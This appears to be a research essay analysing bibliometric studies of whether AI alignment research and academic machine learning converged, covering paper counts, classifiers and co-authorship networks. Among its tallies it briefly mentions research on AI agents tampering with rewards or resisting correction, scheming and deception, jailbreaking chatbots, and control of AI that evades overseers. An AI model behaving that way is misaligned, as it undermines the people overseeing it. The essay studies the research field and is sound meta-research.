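Berkeley's prominence may partly reflect how Kirchner and colleagues compiled the arXiv list. They started from Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) and cautiously added papers by hand to minimise false positives. Riedel and Deibel had built the database partly to help donors assess organisations working on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

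Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of the formal research produced since 2016 by 17 organisations, including Russell's centre, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They asked these organisations for their publications, but relied largely on the reference lists of review articles to find work from elsewhere. A reinforcement learning paper from Russell's centre was therefore much more likely to be included than a similar paper from a university with no safety centre.

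Riedel and Deibel's database has 92 technical safety papers in conventional formats from 2019, of which 19 had no link to any of the 17 organisations. For 2020, 32 of 82 had no link. The outside share in the database nearly doubled, but this may be because the organisations were slow to report their newest work. Riedel and Deibel also charted how often the 17 organisations collaborated with one another, but not how often they collaborated with outside academics, which would have given a baseline for co-authorship.

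Riedel and Deibel also selected papers by motivation, leaving out any that researchers would probably have written without concern about transformative AI. They did this because far too many papers are merely relevant to safety to include them all. But the rule excludes ordinary academic work on the same problems, so it makes the two communities look separate partly by definition.

A commenter who had co-written one of the listed papers pointed out the effect. The database included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind, but not another Hendrycks paper from the same year that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-author. It also listed DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, but omitted university papers on almost identical topics. Riedel answered that the bias was towards safety organisations rather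 than large ones. He added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review, along with most of the similar DeepMind papers.

The measured overlap depends on whether the university papers are counted as alignment research. Including them would give alignment and academic robustness research shared authors and topics, while excluding them would remove most of those researchers from the alignment side, even though their work would be the same.

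### Telling alignment papers from their references

Kirchner and colleagues first found a spurious fall in the number of alignment papers on arXiv after 2020, because many of the reading lists they used dated from 2020 or earlier. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they had collected from the papers cited in them.

The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Kirchner and colleagues considered the performance good, and it was good enough for their purpose. But the classifier rated the cited paper as more like alignment research in about a quarter of such pairs, so the two sets of texts overlapped considerably.

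That overlap says less about academic ML in general. Alignment authors had chosen the cited papers because they were relevant, so the comparison was with their nearest neighbours. The cautious selection also left some genuine alignment papers among the references, where the classifier lost marks for recognising them. Suppose a fifth of the cited papers were really alignment papers, and the classifier ranked them above a listed paper half the time. If it ranked the remaining pairs correctly 81% of the time, the measured AUC would be

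$$0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.75$$

Nor can the figure distinguish mutual citation from one-way borrowing.

Another test used Riedel and Deibel's database directly. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers and GPT-3 to decide which entries were safety research, as part of *RAFT*, a set of practical classification tasks for language models. Both received instructions and 50 labelled examples. Their scores were the average F1 across the two labels. F1 combines the share of papers given a label that belong under it with the share of papers belonging under the label that receive it. The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3 scored 0.656, where 1 is perfect and always choosing the more common label would have scored 0.344.

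The rejected entries were difficult cases because Riedel and Deibel had imported them from other reviews and bibliographies. In *TAI Safety Research*, a public version of the data, one paper labeled "not TAI safety research" is about making reinforcement learning more stable in simulated control tasks. Crowd workers are not machine learning researchers, and specialists might have done much better. Still, when a label depends on why someone wrote a paper, the title and abstract may not be enough to assign it.

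### What the citation map showed

Citation data depends less on the alignment community's own reading lists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, maintains a map of science that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having a programmer specify it.

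They began with 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety keywords. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, they kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant to safety. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The table also includes two clusters that they described but did not count among the eight.

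| Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Making machine learning models interpretable | 3,521 | 86% |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
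| Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |
| *Not counted:* AI risk and the future of AI | 1,268 | 41% |
| *Not counted:* NLP, including how models represent language | 548 | 16% |

Where the table has two figures, the higher one is from the main text and the lower one is from the appendix. The estimates' margin of about 10 points is too small to explain the gap between 81% and 56%.

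"Relevant" here refers to subject matter. Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety because much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, though they knew of some researchers in the area who worried about badly specified goals. The most-cited papers in these clusters were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. Russell co-wrote the first of those two in 2000, and Abbeel co-wrote the second in 2004. The Berkeley connection thus grew out of academic research older than most of the alignment community.

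The cluster on AI risk tells us the most about whether the communities were separate. Its four most-cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems* set out a technical agenda, but five years later its citation links still grouped it with books about the future of AI rather than with the research on robustness or reward learning.

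The map assigns each paper to one cluster, so it could hide substantial links from *Concrete Problems* to the technical literature. Schunn raised a similar objection about cognitive science. The map also covers scholarly publications and preprints, not forum posts. Even so, the literatures on AI risk and on the technical problems had mostly formed around different works.

Toner and Acharya reported the countries where authors worked, but not whether they worked at universities, companies or alignment non-profits. The United States led in all three areas, with China growing fast in robustness and the European Union a close second in interpretability. *The state of global AI safety research*, published later by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, listed Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers of safety research and ranked Google first for highly cited articles.

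ETO used a much broader definition of AI safety, which included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. It counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research, and found that output grew 315% over the period. Toner and Acharya's clusters had suggested less than 1%. By ETO's definition, academic institutions were already at the centre of AI safety before ChatGPT, but that definition includes many people with no connection to the alignment community.

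The same problem affects an earlier count. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work published up to 2019, refining their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found that publications rose markedly from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most growth. Far fewer papers covered reward hacking or how to interrupt an AI system safely, which are both closer to the alignment community's concerns. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more technical safety articles than any other journal, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems. Much of the growth therefore came from academics using older methods for ordinary applications. Juric and colleagues also noted that many interesting ideas appeared only on blogs or in their comments, and that this made reinvention more likely.

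### Who counts as an alignment researcher?

There is good evidence that the two communities shared people and topics in reinforcement learning before 2022, at least at Berkeley. Both communities also studied adversarial examples, though academics and company researchers had developed that topic mainly for their own reasons.

Evidence of contact with NLP is weaker. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a 2017 grant of $1.3 million for Liang, an NLP professor, and three graduate students to work on safety and alignment. Kirchner and colleagues' "tool alignment" group also shows that alignment researchers were interested in language models before ChatGPT. But Kirchner and colleagues searched only arXiv's artificial intelligence category for missing papers, and NLP researchers usually post in a separate category for language, so the search could easily have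 missed NLP papers that resembled alignment work.

The NLP cluster that Toner and Acharya excluded from their survey contained some papers on how neural networks represent language. Their citations placed them apart from the two main interpretability clusters, so NLP researchers who studied the insides of models may have been somewhat separate from other academics in interpretability, as well as from the alignment community.

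The case for early overlap between alignment and reinforcement learning depends most on whether a study classifies researchers by their funders or by their beliefs. If Levine and Russell had written a paper together in 2019, it would fall entirely within the alignment community when researchers are classified by funder, but might link the two communities when they are classified by belief.

The choice also affects comparisons with later years. If all four Berkeley professors count as part of the alignment community from the start, their many academic co-authors connect it closely to reinforcement learning before 2022, which leaves less room for an increase. If the community includes only people who posted on the Alignment Forum or worked at alignment non-profits, it starts with far fewer connections, and later collaborations with the same professors would look like convergence.

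## Did alignment research enter the main conferences after 2022, and who writes it?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 48 papers on AI safety in 2022, about 1% of all the papers they accepted, and 744 in 2025, about 6%. These figures come from a public tracker, released in 2026, that covers all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Alignment organisations contributed many more papers over this growth period, but most of the increase came from researchers with no visible tie to them.

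### Two counts with nearly the same result

The tracker's developers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify every paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes. The safety class covers the most advanced AI systems and misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intended. The other classes are truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

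Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, counted safety papers in *Whose Safety?* to find out whether the field addresses harm to Black communities. None of the 2,182 safety papers they found named such communities in its abstract. Their ten venues are the tracker's three conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, three NLP conferences and three ethics conferences.

| Year | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers | Share | Share at the ten venues |
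|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% (with 2022) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% (with 2021) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences rose more than 15-fold, but their share of all papers rose only about sixfold because the conferences themselves grew quickly. The missing NeurIPS papers probably have little effect on the 2026 share, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

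The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, which fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS in the spring for a meeting in December, so many projects begun after the release could not have appeared at a conference before 2024.

### Are the counts independent?

The close match between the two counts is weaker confirmation than it looks. About 40,900 of Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers come from the tracker's three conferences, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two projects list exactly the same number of papers from those conferences. The projects also classified papers with closely related models; Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

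Their definitions overlap even more. Silva and Oduro's safety class is called "Frontier & Misalignment", like the tracker's, and their other three classes are almost the same too. All 17 of the tracker's topics appear among their 19. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their topics from published research agendas, so both projects may have drawn on the same material. Their agreement shows that this way of classifying papers gives stable results, but it is little help in deciding whether the definition is a good one.

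Silva and Oduro did more to test their labels. They had a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the classification on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper, as either safety or ethics, in 98% of cases. One of the researchers then judged the 30 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with Gemma on 18, all of which the study had kept and the researcher would have dropped.

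A second stage was meant to catch such mistakes. The first stage kept doubtful papers, producing 3,172 safety candidates, and in the second a model removed those in which safety was only a minor point, leaving 2,182. The two models agreed on 85% of second-stage labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. Kappa was low partly because so many papers passed, and the human judge backed the study's label in 29 of 34 disputes.

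The strictness of this stage hardly affects the rise in percentage points, but it greatly affects the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the looser count ran about 1.5 to 2 points above the stricter one every year. Adding 1.5 points would put safety at about 2% of papers in 2020 and 8% in 2025, a fourfold rise instead of their headline 13-fold. Because the multiple starts from only 34 papers, it is sensitive to small changes in the count, so the change in share is a better guide.

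### Machine learning and NLP venues

In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the papers at ethics conferences (3.7%) than at machine learning and NLP conferences (3.1%). Silva and Oduro describe the ethics conferences as venues that safety research barely enters, and they found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at the machine learning and NLP conferences. But those conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the collection, so a random sample of papers would give nearly the same figure.

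The 97.1% figure is also not evidence that alignment researchers moved from forums to conferences, because the collection contains no forum posts. It omits workshop papers, preprints and the "Findings" papers that NLP conferences publish alongside their main programme as well.

The alignment community had few links with NLP before 2022. Silva and Oduro's published totals only partly show whether safety later took hold more in NLP than in the rest of machine learning. Safety and ethics papers together made up about 11% of papers at the three NLP conferences and 6% at the four machine learning conferences. Much of that difference could come from ethics, which in their scheme includes most work on social bias in language models.

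Combining the two projects gives a rough estimate for safety alone. The tracker has 1,320 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and Silva and Oduro have about 2,120 at machine learning and NLP conferences over the same years. If the two projects classified papers in the same way, the other 800 or so safety papers appeared at AAAI and the NLP conferences. They made up 3.0% of the papers there, compared with 3.2% at the tracker's three conferences. Safety research therefore does not seem to have been confined to the largest machine learning conferences, although this estimate can't separate NLP from AAAI.

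Open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models appeared most often at NLP conferences. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 of these datasets. Researchers had published 68 at ACL, EMNLP or related NLP conferences, 33 at machine learning conferences, 28 only as preprints and four only in blog posts. The review noted a slight shift away from NLP venues, though some of the recent preprints may still have been under review. Researchers can use a dataset without sharing its makers' reasons for building it, so datasets may be among the easier routes from one community to the other.

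### How the definition of safety changes the count

Under Silva and Oduro's rules, finding small changes to photographs that make an image classifier mistake a panda for something else counts as reliability work, while looking for strings of text that make a chatbot ignore its safety training counts as safety work. The same researcher could have done the first in 2019 and the second in 2024, with the same skills, professional circle and motive.

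Many researchers made a similar move, because much of the field turned to language models. By late 2024 more than 75% of ACL papers concerned large language models, according to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the models' limitations. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts the share above 60% for the main NLP conferences in 2024. If a definition of safety favours language models, the measured amount of safety research will grow as more researchers work on language models, even if interest in safety stays the same.

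Counting robustness papers as safety research inflates the rise but cannot account for all of it. Silva and Oduro classed 549 papers as red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, or as adversarial robustness. Even if all 549 appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, or 3.6% of all papers, compared with at most 0.5% in 2020.

Interpretability was the largest topic in both counts, with 761 of Silva and Oduro's papers and 657 of the tracker's 2,328. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability work as safety whenever it gave general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studied a toy model. An NLP researcher could meet that test with a paper on how a network represents grammar, without having any interest in AI risk.

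Papers on interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2020 and about a third in 2025. If we also exclude these papers and all 549 on attacks and robustness, safety's share of all papers still rises from about 0.2% in 2020 to 1.6% in 2025. Most of the remaining papers are about training models to behave as intended, building safeguards, and supervising or evaluating models. This work also depends on language models, but it is recognisably alignment research regardless of who does it.

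The early counts may also be too low. For 2019, the tracker has nine safety papers, while Riedel and Deibel's bibliography has 92 technical safety papers in conventional formats. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many of those 92 did not appear at the three conferences. A language model applying a 2026 definition built around the most advanced systems could still easily overlook a 2019 paper about a simulated robot that learned the wrong goal. If it did, part of the measured growth came from changes in vocabulary.

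A comparison with Roytburg and Miller, whose broader definition of safety included robustness, verification and all explainability, suggests how much the definition affects the count. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, but Silva and Oduro's own first-stage screen classed only 27% of them that way. It classed nearly a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning, which includes work such as conservative reinforcement learning that uses safety vocabulary in another sense.

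### Safety research that was academic from the start

Under a broad enough definition of AI safety, many academic researchers were already working on it by 2022. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review of 383 papers. They searched the research databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal.

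The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then read titles, abstracts and finally full texts, keeping only papers that were mainly about AI, gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, and offered lessons beyond one narrow application.

The largest group of papers in the final set dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest group dealt with what the review calls undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and included the few papers on existential risk. These topics are among the alignment community's oldest concerns. The researchers also mapped which words occurred together and found one cluster centred on reinforcement learning under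 safety constraints and another on supervised learning, including traditional methods such as random forests.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing a risk. She and Gyevnár argue that AI safety extends the older safety engineering of aircraft, medicines and power stations, and that equating the field with extinction risk excludes researchers who came to it from safety engineering.

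The review is good evidence that academics were writing about safety, and stating it as a motive, well before the surge at the main conferences, but much weaker evidence of how large a part of the field they were. Searching for "robust" in machine learning will return many ordinary statistics papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that excluding most preprints and all forum posts left out a significant part of AI safety research. The safety collection they later compared with ethics papers, which included preprints and ran to July 2025, was more than four times as large. The original search also ended in November 2023, too early to show what happened after ChatGPT.

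By an even broader count, safety research barely grew relative to AI as a whole. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which extends an earlier ETO count to 2023, still put safety at about 2% of AI research.

The narrow counts at the main conferences rise steeply from almost nothing, while ETO's broad count was already large and mostly kept pace with AI research overall. These results are compatible, because research on advanced models and misalignment could have grown rapidly at the leading conferences while a much larger body of work on reliability, security and fairness continued alongside it. The narrow definition is more useful for judging convergence because it is closer to what the alignment community works on, but it still selects papers by subject and does not show who wrote them.

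### Who writes the papers?

The tracker's developers searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or only a passing mention. Of about 2,300 papers whose full text they could obtain, around 600 had a verified link to at least one name on the list.

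In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a link, but that share is very uncertain, since reclassifying two papers would move it to either 33% or 78%. Subtracting the 2019 and 2026 papers from the totals leaves roughly 445 linked papers out of about 1,320 for 2020 to 2025, or a third. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers (16%) had a link, so the share has probably fallen by about half from its 2020 to 2025 level.

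Alignment organisations did enter the main conferences, even though their share of papers on alignment topics fell. The linked papers rose from five to 150 a year, or from about 0.2% to 1.3% of everything the three conferences accepted. Papers without a link rose from four to 804 a year, as a much larger number of other researchers published on the same topics.

The list of organisations is an imperfect way to identify the alignment community. Its developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but including those would raise the 2026 share only to 17% or 18%. More seriously, the list misses people who share the community's convictions but aren't affiliated with a listed organisation. It may also miss new organisations, since *A genealogy of AI safety* counted 24 founded in 2024, many of them very small.

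Other errors run in the opposite direction. The tracker credited Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, with leading 46 safety papers, just behind the MATS fellowship with 48, but the tracker's developers say their software attributed papers to Mila too readily. Many of Mila's members are ordinary academics. Google DeepMind, with 42 papers, also employs many researchers who do not work on alignment.

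| Organisation or funder | Papers led | Papers with any affiliation | Papers crediting its funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – | – |
| Mila | 46 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 | – |
| OpenAI | – | 74 | – |
| Anthropic | – | 51 | – |
| Open Philanthropy | – | – | 120 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | – | 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | 8 |

A dash means that the developers' summary gives no figure. DeepMind researchers appear on 65 more papers than the company led, so they often joined or supervised work that began elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are a fifth of all those with a link, and twelve times the number for any other philanthropic funder. But they are only about 5% of the safety papers that the developers could read, so the alignment community's largest funder cannot be paying for most of the growth directly.

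Of the 144 datasets reviewed in *SafetyPrompts*, 69 had authors only from universities or non-profits, 45 had authors from both industry and academia, and 30 had authors only from companies. The review put universities and non-profits in the same category, so its counts don't distinguish academics from staff at alignment organisations. They do show that company laboratories were not the main source of these datasets.

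### Did academics join, or did the label spread?

The 804 papers without a link in 2026 have two possible explanations. Academics may have taken up the alignment community's problems because they came to share its concerns, or at least found its questions interesting. Or they may have relabelled their existing work because safety had become respectable and well funded.

Some of the evidence suggests that the interest is real. Of the tracker's papers, 164 concern scalable oversight and 55 concern tests for dangerous capabilities. Few academics worked on either before the alignment community promoted them, and the tests were almost absent from the conferences before 2023. Silva and Oduro also found that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew. If the gap between the researchers' loose and strict counts was about 1.5 points throughout, safety was a main aim of roughly a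 quarter of the candidate papers in 2020 and four-fifths in 2025. However, authors can easily follow fashion in an abstract, and neither project checked what the same authors had written earlier.

There is also good reason to think that the label spread. Toner and Acharya's map showed that academics had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples before ChatGPT, and language models gave researchers with that background a new target. Work on the models' failures also grew, as one would expect when a new technology is popular and often wrong. *LLLMs* found that by late 2024 about one in three papers on language models addressed their limitations. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied, 37% described no harm in the abstract.

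Researchers have also had incentives to use the alignment community's language. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Those papers were supposed to engage with existing arguments about that risk, not just mention it, but a researcher could do this by adding a section to a paper already under way. Neither count includes workshop papers, and nobody appears to have checked whether the winners kept working on the subject.

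The alignment community has long disagreed about how to treat outside work. A forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that the usual estimates of the field's size were too low because they left out research by people outside effective altruism. It quoted an estimate of $9.09 million for the whole field in 2017, which excluded anyone working on topics such as auditing or transparency "for other reasons". In the comments, one reader guessed that the community's own organisations did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Because of such disagreements, two people could look at the same list of papers and differ on how much of it was alignment research.

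The same disagreement has continued since the surge. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers and concludes that most were not substantive. It says the great majority came from people trying to build academic careers rather than to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The post offers no data on the researchers' motives, and its author was new to the field. Academics also have to publish regardless of their convictions, as do many fellows at alignment organisations who want research jobs.

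The database's creator started with about 350 safety papers and collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude, a language model, classified about 3,000 of these with confidence as AI safety papers. Several thousand papers that were not clearly about safety had therefore cited at least three from the starting list, which suggests that the safety literature had readers outside its own field. But the starting list leaned towards well-known papers, and if it included popular ones on RLHF, many of the citations may have come from people who wanted a training method and had no interest in alignment.

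Topics closest to the alignment community's distinctive fears remain rare at the conferences. Over eight years, the tracker lists nine papers on control (keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to evade its overseers), 34 on scheming and deception, and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it). Silva and Oduro's counts are lower, at two, 14 and three. If hundreds of academics had adopted the community's whole agenda, there would probably be more of these papers.

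Some of the shortage may be temporary, because the topics are new and conference publication is slow. Each paper was also assigned only one main topic, so a study of how to detect a scheming model might count as monitoring or interpretability rather than scheming. Much of the research on control and scheming appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts.

But work on control, scheming and model organisms is also scarce among the alignment community's own conference papers. Even if organisations on the tracker's list had produced all 48 papers on these topics, those would make up only about 8% of the 600 or so papers linked to the organisations. At conferences, the alignment community mostly presents work on topics that academics also study, such as interpretability, training and robustness. The two groups overlap mainly on topics for which academic machine learning already had methods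 and reviewers, so most of the outside authors probably extended their existing research towards safety rather than joining the alignment community's wider project.

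## Do safety researchers and other academics write papers together?

Alignment researchers and academics write some papers together, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do so more or less often than chance would predict, or whether it has become more common since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The largest co-authorship study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compares AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers. It pools its papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network, so it can't show whether co-authorship changed after ChatGPT's release. A smaller study covers universities, companies and non-profits, but uses only 200 hand-picked safety papers.

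### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 conference papers to 6,442 in two steps. They started with a keyword search. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They then used a language model, which removed nearly half of the papers the search had found. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them, so the final collection probably contains fairly few irrelevant papers.

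Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had written at least two of these papers. Without this filter, the network would have been too sparse to analyse. But it removed 78% of the authors, including any academic who had joined an alignment team for a single paper. Such one-off collaborations could be an early sign of convergence.

Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by vocabulary, so the safety group in their network is not the same as the alignment community. If an NLP professor and a researcher at Redwood Research both write about safety, a paper they write together counts as a link within the safety group. Alignment and academic ML could therefore merge completely without lowering the separation that the study measures. The study is more useful as a trial of the method, because a co-authorship study of alignment would run into most of the same problems.

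### What the 83% counts

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within safety or within ethics, a measure called homophily. They interpret this as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one of the two subjects. Homophily was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

The three percentages reveal how they calculated it. If 73.5% of safety researchers' ties stay within safety and the other 26.5% go to ethics, there are 2.77 ties within safety for every tie between the groups. The same sum for ethics gives 2.14. Then

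$$H = \frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 83.1\%$$

This is exactly the published figure. The formula also reproduces, to within a tenth of a point, the four figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 of the best-connected authors. The calculation therefore leaves out ties to authors they class as mixed, who by their count make up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller's labels are also puzzling. Their "pure" authors use terms from only one of the two lists. Every paper in the collection matches at least one term, so a paper written by a safety author and an ethics author together would make at least one of them mixed. With these labels, no co-authorship tie could link a pure safety author to a pure ethics author, and homophily would be 100%.

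Roytburg and Miller must therefore have used looser labels for the network. They don't explain how, but they may have assigned each author to the side where most of that author's terms fell. Some mixed authors may then have been counted on one side instead of being excluded. Either way, the 83.1% can't be a figure for people who work only on safety or only on ethics.

A more general problem is that the co-authorship ties and the author labels come from the same papers. Suppose two authors have two papers each, including one they wrote together, and a coin toss decided the topic of every paper. If the joint paper is about safety, each author is either pure safety or mixed, so a pure safety author can never have a pure ethics co-author. Under strict labels, co-authorship would look perfectly segregated even though nobody had any preference about whom to work with. Looser labels weaken this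 effect but don't remove it.

Neither of the study's null models corrects for this. Shuffling labels among authors and rewiring co-authorship ties both break the link between a paper's topic and its authors' labels. A fairer test would shuffle topics among papers, keep the author lists fixed, and then recompute each author's label.

The two groups have similar numbers of ties, so if ties were paired at random, about 49% would be between the groups. The observed share was 17%, about a third of that. An unknown part of the gap comes from the way the labels work.

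The 51% of authors in the mixed category may overstate how much contact there was. The list of safety terms includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation". A fairness researcher who once used the word "validation" in an abstract could be counted as mixed without ever having worked on alignment.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the same divide through the content of papers instead of co-authorship. They used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. About 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics, 75% of ethics papers never mentioned safety, and most of the rest mentioned the other field only in passing. Only 163 papers (4.6%) combined the concerns of both fields or argued with the other field's positions.

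Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all of these rarer papers themselves, along with 100 of the others. At first they agreed with the model only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and sometimes changed their minds, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Detecting whether a paper mentions the other field is much easier than grading how deeply it engages, so the 60% and 75% figures are probably more reliable. Together with the co-authorship data, they are good evidence that safety and ethics are largely separate.

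### How fragile are the bridges?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a small elite. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This dependence looks less precarious when the network is compared with random versions of it.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through top authors | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
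|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels leaves every tie in place, so 52.9% is roughly the share that the top authors would account for between any two groups of that size. Only the remaining five points are specific to safety and ethics. The larger gap between the real network and the rewired ones suggests that paths run through the hubs more than the hubs' number of co-authors alone would produce, but that may be just as true of any field organised around large laboratories.

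Roytburg and Miller's numbers don't support their claim that removing well-connected authors destroyed these paths much faster than it did in the null models. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The share through the top 1% fell to zero after 100 removals, which they describe as the central bridges vanishing, but it also fell to zero in both null models. The most likely explanation is that they listed the top authors before removing any, and had removed everyone on the list by then.

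The homophily figures are better evidence for bridge authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, or from 4.9 ties within groups for every tie between them to nearly ten. The well-connected authors had therefore supplied more than their share of the ties between safety and ethics. However, those 400 people make up 9% of the network, which is more than a handful.

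The distance results are also weaker than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs that a chain of co-authors could connect within a given number of steps.

| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In their main comparison, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be that close. Much of the apparent gap between the fields comes from safety researchers' close ties to one another. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

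The benchmark of 21.5% also looks high. With the group sizes Roytburg and Miller give for pure authors, the average over all three kinds of pair would be about 18.6%. The higher figure probably comes from assigning labels across the whole network, including mixed authors, who tend to be better connected. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

Two-thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later, so the pooled network mostly describes the period after ChatGPT's release. There is no separate network for earlier years to compare it with. The published version links to the code and filtered data, which would let others split the network by year.

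### A network of 200 safety papers

The other main source is closer to the question because it looks at who collaborates within AI safety. In the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together?*, Anna Thieser and a fellow social science PhD student presented co-authorship networks based on 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They asked readers to check the data.

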